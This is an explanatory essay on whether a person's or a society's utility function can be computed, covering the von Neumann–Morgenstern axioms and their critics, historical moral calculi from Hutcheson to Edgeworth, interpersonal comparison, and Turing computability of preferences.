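# Can a utility function for a person or a society be computed?

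## What a utility function is and what it would take to compute one

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers or that are better. Economists use utility functions to describe what people choose, and decision theorists use them to work out what it would be rational to choose. Utilitarian philosophers, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, use them to work out what a person or a government ought to do. All of them write u(x) for the utility of outcome x, but this notation doesn't supply the numbers. People have tried on and off for about three hundred years to find those numbers for a real person or a whole country.

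The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. If a traveller likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent that ranking, and 1, 2 and 100 represent it equally well. This kind of utility is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters.

Ordinal numbers stop being useful when outcomes depend on chance. A gamble with even odds between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one with even odds between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But if only the order matters, relabelling the 5 as a 10 doesn't change the person's preferences, and the second gamble then averages 5. Averages are meaningful only with cardinal utility, whose numbers also show the relative sizes of differences, such as whether Bangkok is close behind Cardiff or barely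 ahead of Amsterdam.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 how to find this out, as the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern did later. Their method uses lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The traveller is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent between the two options. If that happens when the chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If it happened at 1/10, Bangkok would be only slightly better for her than Amsterdam.

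The 0.75 is also the lottery's expected utility, which is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, all added up:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here that comes to ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The calculation assumed that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with four conditions on her preferences. In their statement below, A ≼ B means that she finds B at least as good as A, A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1−p)B} is a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise B. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries.

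- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. She can compare any two options, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then some probability p makes {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B. However bad A is, a small enough chance of it is a price she would pay for a shot at something better than B.
- Independence: for any A, B and C and any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third thing into both sides does not change which side she prefers.

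The theorem fails without the "if and only if" in the last condition. Suppose someone considers any chance of a trip to Cardiff, however slim, as good as the trip itself, and ranks only a sure trip to Amsterdam lower. She satisfies the first three conditions and the "only if" half of the fourth. But no expected utility fits her preferences, because it would rank a sure trip to Cardiff above an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, and she is indifferent between them. The "if" half rules her out because both options include a half chance of Cardiff, and removing it would require her to be indifferent between Cardiff and Amsterdam, when she prefers Cardiff.

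For a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that can be built from them, the theorem proves that a person's preferences satisfy the four conditions exactly when there is a function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs u by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For each outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which she is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is p. By independence, each prize in a more complicated lottery can be replaced with its equivalent gamble, and multiplying out the probabilities then reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers the lottery where it is higher.

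So the proof also gives a method for computing u, at least for a respondent who knows her preferences and satisfies the axioms, which real people often violate. For the three holidays, a single question is enough to complete the computation.

The only arbitrary step in the recipe is the choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends. Starting from 1 and 5 would have put Bangkok at 4, and the new function, u′ = 4u + 1, would describe the same traveller equally well. In general, a·u + b works as well as u for any positive a and any b, so preferences determine everything about a person's utility function except its zero point and its unit. Temperature scales have the same freedom. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degrees of different sizes, but if one gap in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

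### From one person to a society

For one person the freedom is harmless. It stops being harmless when there are two. A social welfare function is a rule that turns the preferences or utilities of all members of a society into one ranking or one number, and the simplest is the utilitarian sum:

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

Suppose two travellers have identical preferences, each with a utility of 1 for Cardiff and 3/4 for Bangkok on a scale from 0 to 1, and there is one ticket to each city. Their total utility is 1.75 whoever goes where. The theorem also permits a scale from 0 to 10 for the first traveller. With her utilities on that scale, the total is 10.75 if she goes to Cardiff and 8.5 if she goes to Bangkok, although nothing about either person has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that one of them may find Cardiff "a dream come true" while the other finds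 it "the best of a bad lot", and their preferences, including those over lotteries, could still match perfectly. Adding their utilities requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins denied that science could supply one.

### Earlier attempts at the sum

Moral arithmetic is much older than the theorem. In the 1720s, the philosopher Francis Hutcheson published *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, whose title page promised "a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*. Hutcheson set M = B × A, where M is the amount of public good a person produces, B is her benevolence and A is her ability. He then measured virtue as B = M/A, correcting for self-interest by subtracting from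 M any private gain she stood to make and adding any loss the deed caused her.

Hutcheson used the formula to grade people. He had a separate rule for grading actions, which was that the virtue of an act grows with the quantity of happiness and the number of people who enjoy it. The best act therefore procures "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". He added that the "Dignity, or moral Importance of Persons" may make up for numbers, which means giving each person a weight, but he gave no way to find its value. He admitted that the whole exercise might look "extravagant and wild".

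Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, came closer to a procedure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, published in 1789. Later writers named it the felicific calculus. It has seven variables, which Bentham called circumstances:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty or uncertainty
- propinquity or remoteness, that is, how soon the pleasure or pain comes
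- fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not
- extent, the number of people affected

Bentham's instructions read much like a modern algorithm. One picks an affected person, values every pleasure and pain that the act produces, both at first and afterwards, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. After doing this for each person, one adds up the good balances, adds up the bad ones, and compares the totals. Bentham wanted people to keep this procedure in view as a standard, and thought an actual deliberation was more exact the closer it came to the procedure. He did not expect anyone to go through it before every moral judgement or every law.

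The loop works but lacks input, because Bentham gave no rule in that chapter for turning an intensity into a number or for putting two people's intensities on one scale. He pointed out that people who value an estate in land already allow for how long the owner will hold it, how certain the title is and how soon possession comes. But the intensity of the pleasures it will bring "is never thought of", since that depends on what each owner does with it. Bentham offered this as proof that people already calculate as he recommended. It seems at least as good a proof that they use the figures they have and leave out intensity.

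Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, an economist of the next century, wanted to supply the missing figures from the psychology laboratory. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs the system of his first book, of 1877. Each sentient being s gets pleasure

π = k(f(y) − f(β))

from an amount y of stimulus (in practice, of material means). Here f rises ever more slowly as y grows, β is the threshold below which there is no pleasure at all, and k is the being's "capacity for pleasure". Edgeworth then asked how to divide a fixed stock of stimulus so that the sum of all the pleasures is greatest. If everyone has the same k and β, the shape of f settles the matter and equal shares win; nobody needs to know a single number. If the k's differ, the numbers decide everything. With a logarithm for f, the usual choice in the psychophysics of the time,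 a being with twice the capacity gets twice the share.

Edgeworth based the k's on what he called the order of evolution, and nobody had measured them. He wrote that "sound utilitarianism" never meant that Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, should count for one, and he extended the reasoning to human races, sexes and classes. Baccini concludes that inequality was part of the design from the start and that the apparent neutrality of science served to justify existing hierarchies. An earlier commentator had instead seen a neutral framework that Edgeworth later spoiled.

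In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth set out to show that mathematical reasoning is possible "without numerical data", as in the case of equal shares. But he also hoped that somebody would measure utility. In a passage reproduced in the collection *quotes hedonimetry*, he imagined a "psychophysical machine", the hedonimeter, which would register the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment, with some error. Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, describes him as believing that utility was directly measurable and that progress in "physio-psychology" would help.

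The machine was never built, and economists turned away from measuring pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes this change. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings, since no accurate procedure for measuring pleasure existed. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether. Four years later Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later brought back cardinal utility, but with a different meaning. Bentham would say that his traveller prefers Cardiff because it has more utility. In the newer theory her preference comes first, and the utility function u is a summary of her preferences that she need never feel or consult.

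The choice between these meanings greatly affects what one would have to measure. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls the two views happiness theory and preference theory. He rejects the first, partly because people want real achievements and the good of others as well as pleasant states of mind. In his example, a patient named Ron has pneumonia and, because he has the facts wrong, asks for a drug that will not work. Harsanyi argues that, for ethics, Ron's utility function should follow his informed preferences, the ones he would have if he knew everything relevant and made full use of it, rather than his actual ones. This standard is sensible but harder to measure, since informed preferences are, as Harsanyi concedes, theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

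### Six questions

"Can a utility function be computed?" runs together several questions whose answers need not agree.

1. Does the function exist? A person may be unable to say whether teaching two more people to read is better or worse than enabling two more to reach the age of sixty, or whether the two are equally good. If she has no ranking there, no single function represents her.
2. Is there an algorithm for it? Someone who wants a computer program to finish eventually, and cares about nothing else, has a perfectly definite utility function: 1 if the program halts, 0 if it runs for ever. Alan Turing's work of the 1930s implies that no algorithm computes it for every program.
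3. Can anyone learn its parameters? A traveller who picks Bangkok over an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has revealed that her number for Bangkok is at least 0.5. It could still be 0.51 or 0.99.
4. Can many people's functions be combined? The two travellers with their two tickets are the smallest case.
5. Can one find the best option in reasonable time? A council that knows exactly how much it values every package of projects, and has thirty projects to accept or reject, faces 2³⁰ packages, a little over a billion. With a hundred projects no computer could go through the list.
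6. Do computers and data change any of this? A complete record of both travellers' bookings would probably sharpen the estimate of 0.75. It would leave the exchange rate between the two of them exactly where it was.

### Three kinds of unknown parameter

An unknown parameter is a number needed to compute the function (a weight, a curvature, an exchange rate between people) whose value nobody has established. Hutcheson's dignity, Bentham's intensities and Edgeworth's k are examples. They are unknown in different ways, and much of the argument over whether utility is computable comes from ignoring those differences.

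Some numbers exist but have not been measured. If nobody has asked the traveller about Bangkok, her 0.75 is unknown, and asking her may be enough to find it. She may also need to reflect, because what looks like a gap in her preferences may be a definite answer she has not yet worked out.

Other numbers would remain unknown whatever data we collected. Statisticians call a parameter identified when only one value fits all the data that anyone could collect. If the data consist of preferences, the exchange rate between the two travellers' scales is not identified, because every positive value fits every choice they could make, so more surveys would not help.

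Some numbers are moral choices. Suppose Edgeworth's machine existed and showed that one person gets twice the pleasure from the same means. That would measure k, but it would not settle whether she should get the larger share. A reader could accept the measurement and still think that the worse-off person has the stronger claim. Bentham's propinquity raises the same issue. A psychologist can study how much less people care about a pleasure because it is ten years away, but a legislator has to decide and defend how much less it should count when it will belong to someone not yet born.

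Whether a given number can be measured or has to be chosen depends partly on what one takes utility to be. Edgeworth thought the exchange rate between two people's utilities was a quantity that could be measured once the right instrument existed. That instrument would measure pleasure, so it would not help someone who defines utility by preference alone. Under her definition, no data could determine the rate. She can still add the two travellers' utilities, but she has to choose the rate herself.

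## Whether a person's preferences fit a utility function at all

The traveller choosing between holidays was an easy case because she could always say which of two options she preferred, or that she was indifferent, and her answers never conflicted. But someone whose preferences break any of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has no expected utility function, however many questions they answer. Critics have disputed all four axioms, though some failures are more serious than others.

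### Completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were unsure about the completeness axiom. In a passage quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), they called it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that assumes completeness is appropriate or even convenient. The game theorist Robert Aumann went further in 1962: he thought all the axioms implausible as descriptions of people, but found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". In his view, then, a perfectly rational person could leave some options unranked.

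Economists can close gaps in a person's preferences by defining preference as choice. A student who must accept one of two job offers by Friday will then have a preference by Friday. But this definition leaves out whatever made the choice hard. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and a person can lack such a judgement. The theorem assumes a full set of judgements. In *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory*, MacIver compares this to assuming omniscience.

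The best-known argument for gaps uses an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls it the small-improvement argument, a name due to the philosopher Ruth Chang. With a pay rise as the improvement, it goes like this:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
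2. The legal career with a small pay rise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the pay rise is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either.

The step to 4 relies on the principle that if two things are exactly equally good, anything better than one is better than the other, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than both. So if the careers were equally good, the pay rise would have made one better than the other, but by premise 3 it didn't.

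Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove in *Small amendment arguments* that the argument is valid exactly when this principle holds for the three options. So someone could keep completeness by giving up the principle. She would say that the legal and musical careers are tied, and that the better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career but only tied with the musical one. But a utility function can't represent these preferences. It would have to give the two original careers the same number and the better-paid legal career a higher one, which would rank the better-paid legal career above the musical career. No single function fits the first three judgements.

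*Why Not Subagents?* gives a smaller example of the same problem. Someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, and has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. If "no preference" meant equal utility, all three pizzas would have the same utility, so she could not prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, describes two ways to challenge these judgements. One is that very different things are hard to compare, so the student may not know which career is better. This is plausible for some choices, but less so for a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, an example from the encyclopedia's entry on preferences.

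The other way is to say that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. For some men, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Perhaps it is likewise neither true nor false that the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one. If so, premise 3 is not true, and the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. It could even be true that either one career is better or they are equally good, without there being a fact about which of these possibilities holds.

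The philosopher John Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability of Raz's kind. His argument relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample in a holidaymaker who prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and has no other preferences about size. Ireland is not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle would make France definitely better, and hence definitely large, which it isn't. Broome has since accepted that the principle has exceptions. Vagueness may still be the right account of most hard choices, but he can no longer use the principle to prove that it must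 be.

Chang thinks vagueness is the wrong account of hard choices. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the matter by deciding to call him bald. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, she points out that we can't settle a choice between investment banking and interior design this way, because declaring one career better leaves the question of how they compare as open as before. Her opponents attribute this to anxiety about making a big decision. She responds with the example of a teacher who must judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little is at stake, but declaring one child the winner still doesn't settle the question.

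She herself thinks the careers are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equally good. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two things can also be "on a par". One of her arguments starts from Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to somebody clearly worse than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. She says a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart too.

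Elson objects in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that the argument relies on vagueness in "is comparable with". One could prove in the same way that a man with a full head of hair is bald, by starting with a man who has no hair and adding one hair at a time. Chang denies that the phrase is vague, but the objection seems strong, since one can build a chain like hers with almost any vague word.

### A set of functions in place of one

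Incomplete preferences still have a numerical form. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that drops the assumption that a person can compare any two options. Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated, but held if a finite number of linear functions defined the preferences, or if he strengthened the assumption that takes the place of continuity.

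In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a full counterpart to the original theorem. Suppose that a person's preferences over lotteries are transitive and independent, and also continuous in a sense that doesn't presuppose that she can compare everything. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

A is at least as good as B for her if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in U.

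If the functions disagree, she has no preference. Suppose the student's set contains two functions. Both give 0 to a dull office job and 1 to her dream job, and they rate four other careers as follows:

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Law with a pay rise | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Clarinet | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Music publishing | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Both functions rank law with a pay rise above law without it, so she prefers it. They rank law and the clarinet in opposite orders, even after the pay rise, as in Raz's example. Averaging the two functions would not reproduce this, because law and the clarinet would both get 0.60 and the pay rise would then break the tie.

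The set can also imply preferences that are not obvious from the table. She cannot rank music publishing against law or against the clarinet. But suppose somebody offers her a coin toss between law and the clarinet. The toss is worth 0.55 on u₁ and 0.65 on u₂, and publishing is worth more on both, so she prefers publishing to the toss.

Asking this student the questions that gave the traveller's 0.75 would give a range instead. Given a choice between the clarinet and a gamble between the dream job and the dull one, she takes the clarinet if the chance of the dream job is below 0.4 and the gamble if it is above 0.8. Between 0.4 and 0.8 she has no preference, so there is no single point of indifference.

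The dispute over hard choices is partly about what such a set of utility functions represents. If the student simply doesn't know her own ranking, one of the functions is hers, and reflection may reveal which. If "better" is vague, each function is an acceptable way to make it precise, and none is the true one. For Rabinowicz, two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either, so the functions would represent preferences she could reasonably have. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, but only in the first does the student have a single function that a longer questionnaire could discover.

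### Transitivity

Transitivity is easiest to doubt where differences are too small to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. But she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A utility function that gave neighbouring cups equal utility would give all thousand equal utility, which contradicts that preference.

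A defender can answer that she is wrong about the neighbours. Perhaps each grain makes the coffee worse by a thousandth of a point, too little to taste but adding up to 0.999 points over the row. This seems reasonable for coffee, but it is harder to accept for anyone who thinks a utility function only summarises preferences, because it implies she has 999 preferences she would deny having.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's version has higher stakes. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and each setting hurts imperceptibly more than the one before. Every week he may turn it up one step for $10,000, but he can never lower the setting. Each step looks worth taking. At the top he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

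Small differences can also make preferences circular. Someone is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and each time she finds the other two colours equally good in both boxes. This depends on the same oddity as the coffee example, since she prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, yet finds each of them only as good as the one in box 3.

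Preferences can also run in a circle when a person changes the standard of comparison. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that a buyer might compare one pair of cars by speed, a second by safety and a third by beauty, and that her preferences then need not be transitive. Broome replies that if the comparison changes how she sees a car, the description of the option should include that change, and that if it doesn't, the car's desirability should stay the same. Donald Davidson defended transitivity as part of what "prefer" means, comparing it to length, which we could not measure if "longer than" ran in circles.

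These cases are all invented. They make it plausible that people sometimes have circular preferences, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Independence

The economist Maurice Allais attacked independence in the early 1950s with a pair of choices. In the version in the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
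|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for sure. They also prefer L₃ to L₄, since they may get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. In both cases, the riskier lottery pays $9 more on average.

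No expected utility function allows both preferences. Set u($0) = 0, which the free choice of zero point permits. Preferring L₂ to L₁ means that

u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400), or 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500).

Preferring L₃ to L₄ implies the opposite inequality, 0.33u($2,500) > 0.34u($2,400). The two choices differ only in what tickets 35–100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever lottery she picks. By independence, they should not affect her preference.

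These people's reasons sound sensible, and Broome's treatment of the cars suggests a way to explain their choices without calling them confused. Getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 may be worse than simply getting nothing. Suppose simply getting nothing is worth 0, $2,400 is worth 1, $2,500 is worth 1.04, and the extra disappointment lowers the value by d. Then L₃ beats L₄ by 0.3432 to 0.34. L₁ is worth 1.0032 − 0.01d, so L₂ beats it whenever d is above 0.32.

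Including disappointment in the description of an outcome makes the choices fit a utility function, but it adds another unknown parameter, or many more if each missed prize causes its own kind of disappointment. A theorist who may redescribe outcomes without limit can make any set of choices consistent, and then the function no longer predicts anything.

Most theorists who have relaxed the axioms in response to Allais have relaxed independence. A person who violates independence may still rank every lottery, and we can usually represent her ranking with numbers. But under expected utility, one number for Bangkok was enough to determine how the traveller ranked every lottery over the three cities. Without independence, we can't work out what she thinks of a gamble between the cities just from what she thinks of each one.

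### Continuity

Some people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10. Give their present situation a utility of 0, an extra $10 a utility of 1, and death a utility of −M. If they refuse the gamble when the chance of death is p, then (1 − p) − pM < 0, so M must be greater than (1 − p)/p. If they refuse at one in a million, M must be above 999,999. If they refuse at every chance above zero, no finite M is large enough.

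Some people say they would never accept any chance of death in exchange for $10. The usual reply is that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing a street carries a small chance of death. Either they haven't noticed that they take such gambles or they don't have the preference they claim. This is a good reply to most people, but it doesn't show that someone who refused to cross would be irrational.

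Suppose someone compares outcomes by health, and considers money only when health is equal. These preferences are called lexicographic because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The philosopher James Griffin called this kind of priority "trumping". If health varies continuously, no utility function fits these preferences, even when every outcome is certain.

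To see why, suppose she had a utility function. At each level of health, it would give an outcome with $1 a higher number than an outcome with $0, leaving a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different levels of health can't overlap, because she ranks every outcome with better health above every outcome with worse health. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of health would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because a continuous range of health levels has more points than there are fractions.

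A strict priority can still fit a utility function if the first consideration comes in whole units, such as lives saved. The function u = h + m/(1 + m) ranks one more life (h) above any sum of money (m), because the money term never reaches 1. The problem returns with gambles, because this function gives a one-in-a-million chance of saving a life a value of only 0.000001, less than that of a modest sum of money. Someone who would still choose the chance over the money, however small the chance became, violates continuity.

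She could still represent her preferences by assigning each outcome a pair of numbers and comparing the first numbers, then the second if the first are tied. A computer could do the comparing. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* makes the general point that the values in such a representation need not be real numbers.

### Money pumps

A defender of the axioms can accept all these cases and say that the people in them are irrational. The traditional argument for this is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer sells her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

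The coffee drinker is vulnerable too. She is indifferent between neighbouring cups, so she may agree to swap her unsweetened coffee for the next cup, and so on down the row, and then pay to get the first one back.

The money-pump argument assumes that the collector can combine stamps with money, and that each swap is still worth some further payment to her, however much she has already paid. She could also see what the dealer is doing and leave. In an online discussion of whether people have utility functions, one commenter wondered why nobody had got rich by exploiting people without them, and suggested that most people ignore clever-looking bets. So the argument is better evidence that something is wrong with circular preferences than that people who have them will lose money.

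Someone who cannot rank some of her options seems open to a similar loss. In Chang's example, a person cannot rank a job in investment banking against one in interior design, and picks design. She is then offered the same banking job without its year-end bonus. She cannot rank that against design either, and switches to banking. Both choices were permissible, but they leave her with a worse job than the one she first turned down.

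But the career-changer can avoid the loss much more easily than the stamp collector can. The collector prefers each swap, so she must act against a preference to refuse one. The career-changer had no preference between design and the second banking job, so she can turn that job down without this conflict. She only needs to follow the rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already refused. Chang notes that the vagueness view gives similar protection, because no consistent way of making "better" precise would rank design above banking with the bonus, banking with the bonus above banking without it, and banking without it above design.

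The rule about refused options lets her take design in one situation and banking in another, provided that she never ends up with something worse than what she gave up. Her choices then depend on her past offers as well as on the outcomes in front of her, so a utility function over those outcomes cannot represent them. If she instead sticks to one precise meaning of "better" throughout, she acts as if she had complete preferences, and someone who saw only her choices could not tell the difference. But the rule doesn't require this, so the threat of a sure loss doesn't prove that a rational person must have complete preferences.

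### Whether an inexact function is still useful

Real people may violate several axioms at once, and their answers can change with how a question is asked. Kaj Sotala concludes in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* that utility functions are a bad model of people. Sotala accepts that a sufficiently complicated function could in principle model someone's preferences, but objects that thinking in these terms is misleading because it treats values as fixed and leaves out how people deliberate.

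Sotala's alternative is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. Suppose option A pays 200 if one event happens and loses 200 if another does, while option B loses 500 in the first case and pays 500 in the second. If the first event has a probability of 0.6, A has an expected value of 40 and B of −100, so an expected utility maximiser always picks A. In decision field theory, a person's attention moves back and forth between the events, and each moment of attention adds weight to one of the options. She picks the first option to reach a threshold. If she is in a hurry, the threshold is low, and she may pick B because she happened to dwell on the second event.

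Such a person could choose A in the morning and B in the afternoon without changing how much she values either payoff. Over a month, her choices might form a cycle even though her values stayed consistent. So inconsistent choices are weaker evidence against a utility function than they seem. Sotala adds that even this theory is too simple, since it assumes that the payoffs keep the same value for her over time.

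Commenters on the essay replied that economists predict behaviour quite well with much cruder models, for instance that people buy less of something when its price rises. Another commenter thought this prediction trivial. It is a weak test of whether people maximise utility, because they could buy less at higher prices without maximising anything. Sotala agreed that a utility function can be a useful simplification in certain situations, as long as its users remember that it is a simplification.

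The simplification causes errors in some decisions but not others. The student's utility for the clarinet ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. An adviser who put it at 0.6 would predict her choice correctly whenever the gamble's chance of the dream job was below 0.4 or above 0.8. If the chance were 0.7, the adviser would confidently recommend the gamble, even though she would have no preference between the gamble and the clarinet.

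## Whether an algorithm for the function exists

A person may satisfy all four axioms and still have a utility function that no computer program can compute, for example if she cares only about whether a program ever halts.

Alan Turing gave "algorithm" a precise meaning in 1936. He described an imaginary machine with an endless tape and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads one symbol on the tape, and the rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule applies next. Given enough time, such a machine can compute anything a modern computer can. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most mathematicians accept, it can also do any calculation a person could do by following fixed instructions. A function is computable if some Turing machine can take any input, print the function's value for that input and stop.

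This standard is lenient because Turing set no limit on how long the machine may run. *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions* (Velupillai, 2010) quotes a letter in which the economist Herbert Simon called Turing computability "an outer boundary". Simon added that neither people nor computers can be expected to solve every large problem within that boundary exactly.

Many utilities will not be whole numbers. A real number is computable if a program can print a fraction as close to it as anyone asks. Fractions, √2 and π are all computable. Most real numbers are not, because all possible programs can be put in a numbered list, and there are too many real numbers for any such list. One uncomputable number is h, the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program on the list halts and 0 if it doesn't. If a program could compute h, we could use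 it to determine which programs halt, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for all programs.

### Finite lists of outcomes

If there are only finitely many outcomes and each has a computable utility, a lookup table is enough to compute the function. A program for the traveller would store 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, and print the number requested. If her utility for Bangkok were h, no program could compute it exactly, but a table could still store it to any fixed number of decimal places.

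A utility function can have an algorithm that nobody has identified. Suppose a biologist's utility is 1 if there was ever life on Mars and 0 if there wasn't. One short program prints 1 and another prints 0. One of them computes her utility correctly, so an algorithm exists even if nobody knows which of the two it is.

Apart from odd cases like h, then, a utility function can be uncomputable only if there are infinitely many options. Nobody faces infinitely many options in a lifetime, but it is often simpler to treat money, time and probability as continuous. Tables are also useless for very long finite lists. The council with a hundred projects would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so it needs a rule that calculates a package's value from its description. Results about infinitely many options concern whether such a rule exists.

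### Why a program cannot recognise a tie

Suppose two programs print the utilities of two options, digit by digit, and a third program has to compare them. If the utilities differ, the third program will eventually detect this, because the approximations will become accurate enough to separate them. But if both are exactly 0.75, it will go on comparing digits for ever, because however many digits have matched, the next might not.

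No program can tell, for every computable number x, whether x equals 0.75. For any program Z, let x be 0.75 + 2⁻ᵗ if Z halts at step t, and exactly 0.75 if Z never halts. This x is computable because we can find it to within 2⁻ᵏ by running Z for k steps. If Z has halted by then, we know x exactly, and if it hasn't, 0.75 is close enough. But a program that could tell whether x equals 0.75 could also tell whether Z ever halts, and no program can do this for every Z.

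Even very simple preferences can involve an indifference that no program can always detect. Someone who just wants as much money as possible is indifferent between two amounts only if they are equal. If the amounts are given as endless decimals, no program can confirm that equal amounts are equal in every case.

Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, avoid the problem by using a weaker requirement. Their shopper ranks bundles of goods, such as 2.5 kilos of rice with 0.7 litres of oil, where every quantity is a computable number. They call her strict preference computable if a program can take any two bundles and confirm that she prefers the first whenever she does. If she doesn't, the program may run for ever. We can find out which bundle she prefers, unless she is indifferent, by running the program on the pair in both orders at the same time.

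Preferences that are computable in this sense must be continuous, meaning that a person who prefers one bundle to another still does after a small enough change to either. Roughly, this is because a program reads only finitely many digits before it stops, so it gives the same answer for any bundles that share those digits. This rules out some lexicographic preferences, such as those of someone who considers money only when health is equal, if health levels are endless decimals. The computer would have to confirm a tie in health before considering money, and it can't do that from finitely many digits. It can make this person's comparisons if health comes in whole numbers.

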